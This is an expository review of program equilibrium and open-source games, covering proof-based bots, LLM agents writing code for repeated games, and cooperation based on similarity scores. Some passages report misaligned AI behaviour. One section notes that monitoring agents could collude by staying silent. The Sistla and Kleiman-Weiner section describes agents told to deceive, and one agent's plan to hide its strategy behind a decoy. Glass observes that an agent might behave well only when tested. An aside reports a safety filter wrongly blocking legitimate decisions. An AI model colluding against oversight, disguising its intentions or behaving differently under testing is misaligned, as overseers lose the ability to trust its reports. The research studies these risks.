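The method also fails with more than two players. With three programs, if each runs the other two with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.1, that is 1.8, so the tenth layer of simulations would average more than 350 runs, and the process may never end. The average number of new runs per run stays below one only if ε is above 1/2, but then the programs would cooperate with a defector more than half the time.

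If a program runs just one randomly chosen opponent, the process ends, but the program may not be able to tell whom to punish. If player 1's simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 2 may have been cheating, or it may have been punishing player 3 for cheating. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go, and each program can look back over a whole history of simulated rounds. Simulating programs can then support any outcome that players can reach by choosing their moves independently and that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation can't support all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers.

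For two players, simulation has a clear practical advantage over proof because it works even on programs that nobody can analyse, as long as they can be run.

### Mixed company and a real tournament

Players who choose their programs independently may choose different kinds. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that DupocBot and the simulating program still cooperate with each other, for much the same reason that two FairBots do. If there were a proof that the simulating program cooperates, DupocBot would cooperate, and the simulating program would copy it, making the proved statement true.

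DupocBot and the simulating program also cooperate with two other proof-based programs. One of them, PrudentBot, requires a second proof before it cooperates, showing that the opponent would be very likely to defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot can therefore exploit unconditional cooperators, whereas DupocBot and the simulating program cooperate with them. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four programs.

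People who tried to write such programs for a real contest had much less success. In 2013, an online community held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's source code. Each of the 21 programs played one round against every other and had ten seconds to choose a move. Glass recounts that the top three all ignored the opponent's code and played at random.

Luck played a large part in that result. Across 100 reruns with the same programs, those three ranked third, sixth and seventh by average score. The programs that ranked first and second defected against almost everyone.

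The tournament doesn't contradict the theory, which shows only that cooperation is stable once both players have submitted suitable programs. A suitable program may still do badly among random players, unconditional cooperators and entries with bugs. Whether cooperative programs would spread therefore also depends on what else is in the population.

### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied this question with a library of eight programs, three of which came from the 2013 tournament. They first put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The researchers proved how each pair of programs would play, since running the proof searches would be impractical.

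In their game, mutual cooperation earned each program 2 points and mutual defection earned each 0. A program that defected against a cooperator earned 3, and the cooperator lost 1.

| Program | When it cooperates | Points against a copy | Points against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Never | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
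| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot | 0 | −1 |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | 2 | −1 |
| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects | 0 | −1 |

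No program earns more than 2 points against DupocBot, so none can gain by entering a population of DupocBots. CupodBot does badly against a copy of itself because, by Löb's theorem, each finds a proof that the other defects, and so defects.

The results for DBot and EBot against DupocBot depend on an unsolved problem. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within *k* symbols. The table is based on the assumption that it doesn't, and Duclaux and colleagues repeated their analysis with the opposite assumption.

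They then let each player choose programs at random with fixed probabilities and computed every equilibrium. There were three kinds of outcome:

- **Full cooperation.** Both players always cooperate and earn 2 points each.
- **Partial cooperation.** Both players choose CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. They both cooperate in 11 of 18 games on average and earn 1.5 points each.
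- **Full defection.** Both players always defect and earn nothing.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. Players can also use other programs that cooperate with it, but only if they choose DupocBot often enough to deter defection. Suppose a player chooses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third. DefectBot then earns 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2 points against that player, the same as a cooperator. If the player chose CooperateBot any more often, DefectBot would earn more than a cooperator.

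The researchers ran replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations to see which equilibrium a population would reach. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together, and in 8, DupocBot was the only survivor.

One reason is that DupocBot loses nothing when it meets a defector. Grim trigger loses a point to each permanent defector in the first round, so in the earlier example it could spread only if it started above a quarter of the population. DupocBot reads its opponent's code before it moves, so it earns as much against DefectBot as another DefectBot would, and it earns more when it meets a copy of itself. In a population of only these two programs, DupocBot would spread from any starting share.

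Slightly fewer populations reached full cooperation in other versions of the test. When the researchers added two programs designed to cooperate with everyone except one proof-based program, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of the added programs defected against DupocBot but let DefectBot exploit it, which gave defectors an advantage. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the unsolved problem, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. The researchers chose the small set of programs in each test, and a different set could favour a different outcome.

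### When programs see only part of each other

Real agents will rarely have complete access to one another's code. They may be able to question each other, or know only that they run on related models. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied partial transparency, in which a program receives the probability that it is facing each of the eight programs.

They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1. Each program also has a level of caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80% probability that the opponent is one it would cooperate with. If the information puts that probability at 85%, it cooperates, and it loses a point if the opponent is actually DefectBot. So even DupocBot can lose to a defector under partial transparency.

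The researchers blurred the programs' identities in two ways, making a program hard to distinguish either from others that behave similarly or from others with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Blurred by behaviour | Blurred by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
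| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in full defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated only part of the time. More transparency made cooperation possible because switching to a defecting program also changed what the opponent saw, and the opponent could defect in return. With the opposite assumption about the unsolved problem, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

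The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move they like, visible information doesn't help, and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome in pure strategies. For example, if a program can see only how its opponent behaves on a set of test questions, a player could submit a program that passes every test and defects in the real game.

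*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studied a version of the problem in which players learn gradually. Each player's chance of cooperating depends on its own adjustable number plus γ times the other player's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Near a starting point where both cooperate half the time, a small increase in a player's number makes it cooperate slightly more and raises the other player's cooperation by γ times as much. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point, and the other's cooperation raises it by 2. The increase therefore raises the player's payoff if 2γ is greater than 1, so learning moves towards cooperation when γ is above 1/2.

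In this basic model, γ is fixed, so neither player can stop responding to the other. A small neural network that learned this dependence starting from zero did not reliably reach cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned that more cooperation could undermine safety arrangements in which AI agents check one another. Suppose each of two agents gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. Mutual cooperation then means that both stay silent, which is collusion against the people relying on the reports. Levine raises the same concern about agents that can read each other's code. On this view, designers should limit what agents that check one another can learn about each other, but have reason to make agents more transparent when they want them to trade or share resources.

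All the players in these results are simple programs or equations, not language models. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase collusion among advanced language models too, but they didn't test any. A language model could enter such a game by writing a program, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the program would be cooperative.

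## Language models writing programs for open-source games

Theorists designed programs such as DupocBot by hand and proved how they would play. A language model in an open-source game has to read a program it has never seen, choose a response and implement it in working code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested these abilities in a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Lin, Zhu and colleagues developed a similar idea at the same time in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), where they acknowledge that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study came first.

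### Can models tell whether a program will cooperate?

The study began with a code-reading test called SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation). It uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python programs. The strategies average 76 lines, and 85 make random choices. A model reads each strategy's code and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the matches to get the correct answers.

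A class name such as "TitForTat" would give the answer away, so there are two harder versions of the test. The masked version removes all comments and replaces the class names with meaningless ones. The obfuscated version also replaces every other name in the code with a random string, although about 2% of the programs kept traces of their original names. The table shows the share of correct answers for seven of the twelve models:

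| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |

The first two are reasoning models. The other five wrote out their reasoning before answering, which helped the weaker ones most. GPT-4o mini scored 49.4% on the original code when it had to answer yes or no immediately.

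The best models' scores fell little when the names were masked, so these models must have followed the logic of the code. GPT-4.1 Nano's score fell 13 points, and it probably relied more on the names. Even o4-mini, which scored best, misjudged about 29 of the masked programs. A model that always gave the more common answer would get at least half of them right.

Programs that make random choices were harder to predict, and some prediction errors are unavoidable. A program that defects with a 5% probability in each round plays ten rounds without defecting about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so even a reader who understood the program perfectly could not reliably predict a particular match.

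The test also covers only one kind of opponent. These four simple strategies show what it misses:

| Strategy | Against a permanent cooperator | Against a permanent defector | Correct answer in SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | Defects from round 2 | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Always cooperates | Defects from round 2 | Yes |
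| Tit-for-tat with an opening defection | Defects once, then cooperates | Always defects | No |

A player deciding whether to defect needs to know whether the other program will retaliate, but in SPARC the answer is the same for a program that anyone can exploit and for two that punish every defection. SPARC's strategies were also written for the ordinary repeated game, so a high score doesn't show that a model can predict a program whose moves depend on its opponent's code.

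### How the agents played

In the main experiment, both players were copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 and has since replaced. A run had ten meta-rounds, and each meta-round went as follows:

1. Each agent reads the rules, its goal, the results so far and the program that its opponent used in the previous meta-round.
2. It describes a strategy in prose.
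3. In response to a second prompt, it turns the strategy into a Python function.
4. The two functions play a ten-round match. Each function receives the moves so far and the current source code of both functions.

An agent can therefore use the opponent's code in two ways. The language model can study the opponent's previous program before it writes a new function, and that function can examine the opponent's current program during the match. The function can only use ordinary programming tools, such as searching the text for certain words, so its analysis is much cruder than the language model's.

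The researchers ran every pairing ten times in two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for collecting either coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. The cooperative policy is to take only coins of one's own colour. If both players do so, each earns 1 point per coin. If half the coins each player takes are the opponent's colour, the losses cancel the gains and both players average zero points.

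The agents had one of three goals, all of which began with maximising their final score:

| Goal | What the instruction added |
|---|---|
| Payoff-maximising | Be efficient and strategic, and defend against attempts to reduce your score |
| Cooperative | Cooperate whenever possible, don't deceive or harm the opponent, and defend yourself if necessary |
| Deceptive | Mislead the opponent where this helps, keeping in mind that it will see your code |

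The cooperative instruction both forbids deception and asks for cooperation, so if these agents behave better than the payoff maximisers, the ban on deception may not be the reason.

### From reading code to reading moves

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated an opponent script access score to measure how much a function uses the opponent's code. Their software marks the input containing the opponent's code and traces where that information goes. If the function stores part of the code in a variable, passes the variable to another function and uses the result to choose a move, each step counts. A function that ignores the opponent's code gets a low score, even if it responds well to the opponent's moves.

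In both games, the score was highest in the first meta-round and then dropped sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the functions also became simpler, as agents stopped analysing the opponent's code and used variants of tit-for-tat instead. In the Coin Game, the functions grew more complex until the last meta-round, when they became slightly simpler. They also relied less on the opponent's code.

The agents still took each other's programs into account in later meta-rounds. In the first meta-round, an agent has no previous program or results to study, so it can respond to the opponent's code only by writing a function that examines it. From the second meta-round on, the language model can read the opponent's previous program itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify the agents' strategies, judged only 9.9% of them to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

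The top three programs in the 2013 tournament also ignored their opponents' code. Glass attributes this to how easily automatic program analysis failed, and notes that a later tournament gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. But the Kimi K2 agents had another reason to stop analysing code. In a ten-round match, the opponent's first few moves give a function a lot of information to use, while the 2013 programs had only one move against each opponent.

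### Payoffs, exploitation and feints

All three types of agent earned the most against cooperative agents. Deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. The payoff maximisers did best in the Coin Game, while no type was consistently ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents permitted to deceive gained no substantial advantage over their opponents in either game.

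GPT-4o also judged whether each new program tried to exploit a weakness in the opponent's previous program, defended against it, copied it or tried to mislead the opponent. The researchers call a misleading program a feint. The results were similar in both games:

- **Cooperative agents** mostly wrote countermeasures. They copied their opponents' logic more often than the other types did, and rarely attempted exploitation or feints.
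- **Deceptive agents** attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly.
- **Payoff-maximising agents** used a mixture of exploitation and countermeasures.

These differences show that the instructions changed what the agents wrote, but they are weaker evidence about what the programs did. GPT-4o saw each agent's prose strategy as well as its code, while the opponent saw only the code. The instructions also told the deceptive agents to describe any planned deception in the prose. A program could therefore count as a feint because of the prose, even if its code misled nobody.

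The paper prints in full one deceptive agent's plan and the program that disguised it. Before the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game against a payoff maximiser, the agent worked out from its opponent's previous program that the opponent chose which coin to chase by a fixed rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. To hide this, it asked for a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, harmless-sounding names for the real calculations, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

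The finished program has neither the decoy nor the comment. It uses inconspicuous names, but anyone who reads the main loop can see that it predicts the opponent's step and scores each possible reply.

The program also has flaws. It counts the opponent's coin as 2 points and its own as 1, although either coin adds 1 point to its score. It therefore favours moves that hurt the opponent, even though the agent's goal was to maximise its own score. It seems to mix up the two coins when it predicts which one the opponent will chase.

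This example also shows the limits of the access score. The program never looks at the opponent's current code, so it should get the lowest possible score, even though the language model based the whole strategy on a careful reading of the opponent's previous program. According to the deceptive agent's analysis, the opponent's function did examine its rival's code, but only for a detail irrelevant to the game, so a program can score high without learning anything useful.

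### Did visible code produce the cooperation?

Letting players see each other's code can support cooperation even in a single round, but every match in this experiment had ten rounds, and the same agents played up to ten matches against each other. A program could therefore reward or punish earlier moves without reading any code, and an agent could respond to a bad match by writing a tougher program for the next one.

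Two ordinary tit-for-tat functions earn 30 points each over ten rounds, the same as two programs that cooperate because they have read each other's code. Both pairs make identical moves, so the payoffs can't show whether cooperation came from reciprocity or from reading code. The turn to tit-for-tat-like rules suggests that ordinary reciprocity produced much of the cooperation in the later meta-rounds.

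This explanation is still possible even though the last round is known. Two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because a program that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 30 for cooperating in every round. A program that could find the planned defection in its opponent's code could threaten to punish it in advance. But language models often cooperate in games with a known end even when they can't see any code, as some of the models in Affonso's study did. The models that Willis, Du and colleagues tested also wrote cooperative strategies without seeing their opponents' programs.

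In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner encouraged agents to use the opponent's code directly. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. Each pair of programs played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

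These looser rules avoided CliqueBot's main weakness, but reciprocity could again explain much of the result. Of the 58 defections, 57 came in the first round or after a round in which at least one program had defected. The prompt also included advice to open with cooperation and a suggestion to fall back on tit-for-tat when the code analysis was inconclusive. A program written this way could cooperate almost all the time without getting any information from the opponent's code.

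Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation, even though they could see each other's strategies.

### Which goals survive selection

The researchers calculated each type's average payoff against every other, using 50-round matches for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then applied replicator dynamics to see which goals would spread.

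In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. A few newcomers of either type would earn less than the agents of the other type around them, so the outcome depends on which type is common at the start.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Coin Game because tit-for-tat is easy to write in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, a program has to detect from movements on a grid whether the opponent is cooperating and, if not, find a way to retaliate.

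The ordinary repeated game can also produce two stable populations, as in the earlier example of grim trigger and permanent defection. The Kimi K2 results look more like that example than like the spread of DupocBot in Duclaux and colleagues' model. The fall in code-reading is consistent with this.

The types are named after the agents' instructions, so the victory of the payoff maximisers doesn't mean that every agent started taking its opponent's coins. Payoff maximisers may cooperate with each other when doing so raises their payoffs. The stability of these populations also falls far short of proving a program equilibrium, because the only possible newcomers were agents with one of the other two goals. An agent that had a fourth goal or wrote better programs might have done well.

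### How far the results reach

All the agents in the main experiment were copies of one model, so shared tendencies may explain why their programs were compatible. DeepSeek-V3 appeared only in the side experiment, where it also played against itself. GPT-4o alone classified the strategies, and it could have mislabeled an ordinary improvement as a response to the opponent.

The agents also knew that the code they saw was the code that would run, which would be hard to guarantee between companies that don't trust each other. Each match had only two players, so the agents never had to work out whom to punish or whether two opponents were colluding against a third.

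The models have probably seen the strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma in their training text. Tit-for-tat is recognizable even with the names removed, because it copies the opponent's last move. The Coin Game is a better test in this respect, and newer evidence suggests that models no longer depend on familiar strategies. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash small neural networks that played repeated games. The model recovered the underlying strategy in 62 of 66 attempts, using only the 1,218 numbers that define each network.

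Crayton also described mixed groups of opponents and asked for the best strategy against them. The model found it in all 20 cases when it could describe the strategy as a simple machine, although no well-known strategy was optimal in 17 of them. It was much worse at repairing faulty networks, succeeding in 4 of 18 attempts. These tasks measure understanding when opponents are fixed, so they don't show how such a model would play an open-source game against another agent.

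### Isolating the effect of code-reading

To find out what visible code changes, researchers have to compare games with and without it. Several studies have done this in competitive games, where one player's gain is the other's loss:

- Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, gave three models a copy of their opponent's previous program in Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other in a computer's memory. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 opened the opponent's code in only 12.8% of rounds and Claude in 99.3%.
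- Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, had five models write programs to beat fixed opponents. The models won more often with a reconstruction of the opponent's program than with no information, and more often still with the real code. Models that did badly without information gained the most.
- *GENSTRAT* (2026) found that models won 0.72 more chips per game when they could see a scripted opponent's program and a description of it in plain language. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 1.30.
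- Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, compared code with prose summaries in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote after seeing the code won an average of 160 points against a set of standard opponents, compared with 99 after it saw only summaries.

The last three results suggest that models can use an opponent's code to win. The first result shows that opening the code often isn't enough, and GPT-5 rarely opened the programs, so careful study of them can hardly explain its gain. None of these games rewards mutual cooperation, so they don't test whether visible code makes agents more cooperative. Players do gain by working together in the coordination games that Lin and colleagues used, but matching the other player's choice is already in each player's interest, so they have little temptation to defect.

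A clean test of whether visible code increases cooperation would use a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that never meet again. All of them would try to maximise their own points, but only half would submit programs that can read the opponent's code. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in such games without visible code. If agents cooperated much more often with visible code, repetition couldn't explain the difference.

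The researchers should then rerun every cooperative program with the code of a permanent defector as input. A program that still cooperates does not use its opponent's code to protect itself, and its cooperation may come from the model's habits or the wording of the prompt. The researchers could also keep one program fixed and ask other agents to find a reply with a higher payoff, which would directly test whether the programs are close to an equilibrium.

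A second experiment could keep the ten-round match and separate the two kinds of reading:

| Version | Model sees the previous program | Function can read the current program |
|---|---|---|
| No code | No | No |
| Reading between matches | Yes | No |
| Reading during the match | No | Yes |
| Both, as in the 2025 study | Yes | Yes |

Cooperation in the last round would be the most informative measure. A function that responds only to earlier moves cannot punish a defection in round 10 of a final match, while one that reads the opponent's current program can detect that defection in advance and defect from the start.

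## Strategies in plain language and similarity scores

An agent without another agent's source code will often have some other information about it, such as a written description of how it decides or a measurement of how alike the two are. In 2026, researchers tested whether such information can support cooperation in a single encounter.

### Nine short texts

Glass replaced the programs of an open-source game with prose. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, one player (the dictator) has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other player or keeps them all. The recipient can't respond. Each player's strategy is a short text that describes how to decide as dictator, and the decision can depend on the recipient's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and works out which choice the dictator's text implies.

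Every strategy met every other strategy in both roles and also met a copy of itself, which made 9 × 9 = 81 decisions. A player who receives *v* units scores ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Thirty units score 3.43 and sixty score 4.11. Over both roles, two players therefore face these payoffs, with the row player's score shown:

| | Other shares | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
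| **You share** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **You take** | 7.54 | 4.11 |

The order of the payoffs makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that order depends on the scoring rule. If the score were just the number of units, two players who share would get 60 each over the two roles, and so would two players who take.

The nine strategies are listed by score, with the number of decisions (out of nine) in which each one shared and in which others shared with it:

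| Strategy | When it shares | Shared | Received a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient cooperates, but not with selfish players | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient reciprocates cooperation | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
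| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient's text seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend on the other player in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

A dictator loses 0.68 points by sharing, while receiving a share is worth 3.43 points, so one more share received makes up for five more given. Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. The Cooperation coalition nearly won because it shared on five fewer occasions than Mirror, which saved it 3.38 points, but it lost 3.43 points because Chivalry took from it.

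The ranking also depends on which strategies enter. Selfish earns 0.68 points more than Mirror against each copy of Generous, so it would have overtaken Mirror if Glass had added 28 more copies of Generous. As with programs, a population of only defectors is still a Nash equilibrium.

### Punishing or protecting unconditional givers

Glass then modelled a population in which strategies that score well become more common. Selection was strong: at each step, a lead of 0.15 points in average payoff multiplied a strategy's odds by about 20. From 2,000 random starting mixtures, the population settled into one of two states:

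- **Enforcement (79.6% of starts).** Mirror, the Cooperation coalition and the Conditional cooperator each make up about a third of the population. Generous dies out.
- **Protection (20.4% of starts).** Mirror makes up 30% and Chivalry 19%, while Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous have about 17% each. The Cooperation coalition almost disappears.

Players nearly always share in both states, and total welfare differs by only 0.3%. The populations differ in how they treat Generous. The Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because sharing with defectors gives them an income. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional giver, so it takes from the Cooperation coalition.

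Two strategies can therefore both refuse to share with Selfish, both share with Mirror, and still punish each other because they disagree about how to treat a third player. Protection wins only if Chivalry starts with a clear advantage over the Cooperation coalition. It also becomes unstable if the amount to divide is below about 26 units, or if around 11% of the people choosing strategies care about total welfare instead of their own score.

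### Judgement instead of proof

Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can recognise the same rule in different words, and it can apply rules that would be very hard to program, such as sharing with anyone who seems kind.

A judge can also settle cases that the texts leave open. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its text allows either sharing or taking. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing, and in a sample reply that Glass prints, it justifies this partly by comparing Mirror to tit-for-tat and calling the strategy "cooperative in nature". Two Mirrors cooperate only because the judge reads them charitably, and a less charitable judge could make them take from each other. Löb's theorem, by contrast, guarantees that two FairBots cooperate.

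To see how much depended on the judge, Glass had two other models repeat all the decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. (Fable 5's safety filters mistakenly blocked eight decisions involving Chivalry, so Claude Opus 4.8 made those.) The disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous for the Cooperation coalition to share with. But the nine texts total only about 500 words, and none was written to confuse the judge. Longer or deliberately ambiguous texts could produce more errors, and a cooperative player loses about five times as much when a dictator misreads it as it would save by once taking instead of sharing.

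In the game, a player's text can't misrepresent what the player will do, because the judge carries out the text itself. But a text can still pass another player's careless test. For example, Anti-exploiter looks for signs of kindness but doesn't check how the recipient would treat Anti-exploiter, so it shares with the Cooperation coalition, which takes from it.

Outside the game, deception is much easier, because an agent could publish Mirror's text and then take everything. Glass acknowledges that others would have to investigate how the agent actually behaves, and that the agent might behave well only when tested.

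The language models in this experiment only applied written strategies and did not choose strategies to maximise their own points. Glass suggests that models which defect in ordinary single-round games might cooperate if they could read the other player's policy, but the tournament doesn't test this.

Lin and colleagues had proposed a related use of language models in 2025. They reasoned that neural networks can't practically read each other, because a network that takes in all of another's parameters has to be larger than it, and two networks can't each be larger than the other. They therefore wrote policies as code and used a language model as an "approximate interpreter", which infers what the opponent's program does and writes a program in response. The model improves this program using error messages and results from trial games, and then the other agent takes its turn.

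The agents, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, quickly found the best joint outcome in three coordination games. They were much less reliable in a task where two agents had to collect food together. The finished programs don't read each other's code during play, so if one player switches to defection, the other can respond only by writing a new program. The procedure also keeps whichever pair of programs earned the highest combined reward. That suits a team, but in a social dilemma it would discard the programs that show whether an agent would defect.

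### Cooperation from a single number

A description of a strategy may contain more than an agent needs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) gives the theory for a simpler case, in which each player submits a policy and both policies receive only a number measuring how different they are. Duclaux and colleagues also limit players' information in their work on partial transparency, but their programs receive probabilities for each possible opponent.

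Suppose both players submit the rule "cooperate if the reported difference is at most 1". The reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Since both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so neither player sees a difference above 1 and both always cooperate.

If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap rises to 0.1. That player then cooperates 80% of the time, and the other player cooperates 90% of the time. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the first player's extra defections raise its average payoff by 0.2 points, while the other player's defections lower it by 0.3. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the gain and the loss are both 0.2, so the player still has no reason to change.

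A similarity score can support the same range of outcomes as full access to source code, but only if it is credible and reflects how the players make the decision at hand. If the score carries no information, the equilibria are the same as in the original game.

Players may also fail to find the cooperative equilibrium. Pairs of randomly initialised policies usually ended in mutual defection when trained against each other. Policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

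### How nine models respond

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had language models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. The prompt defined similarity as how alike the two agents are in reasoning and reaching conclusions about the same strategic problem, and added that the other agent could see the score too. The researchers tested scores from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, with ten replies at each score.

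An earlier prompt gave only a percentage for how similar the agents were. The models interpreted this in at least three ways, including as similarity in values or style and as the probability that their answers were correlated.

| Models | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
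| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at a score of 80%, where it cooperates 70% of the time, then falls to zero |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Mixes both moves at every score and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, as Tewolde and colleagues had found for recent models. Adding one piece of information about similarity was therefore enough to move six of the nine models from near-total defection to full cooperation.

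### The similarity equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers switching strategies assumes that everyone else will keep theirs. In the similarity equilibrium of Kundu and colleagues, all players use the same strategy, and a player who considers switching assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep the current strategy. The strategy is an equilibrium if no switch raises the player's expected payoff under that assumption. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* = 0. When *b* = 1, the players must use whichever common strategy is best for all of them.

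Suppose both players cooperate and earn 2 points each. A player who considers defecting expects the other to defect too with probability *b*, for 1 point, and to keep cooperating otherwise, for 3 points. Cooperation is stable if

2 ≥ *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*,

which means that *b* must be at least 1/2. Now suppose both defect and earn 1 point each. Switching to cooperation earns 2 points if the other player switches too and nothing otherwise, or 2*b* on average. Defection is therefore stable only if 2*b* ≤ 1. Above 1/2, cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium, and below 1/2, defection is.

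The first condition, *b* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), is the condition for grim trigger in the repeated game, with *b* in place of the continuation probability. Gemini 3 Flash wrote this formula in one of its replies.

Several further tests support the idea that models calculate in roughly this way:

- **Larger gains from cooperation.** Payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 lower the threshold to 1/5, and payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0 lower it to 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time from scores of 10 to 30% upwards.
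- **Multiplied payoffs.** Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 1/2, and the models' behaviour hardly changed.
- **More reasoning.** With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at about 50% instead of gradually.

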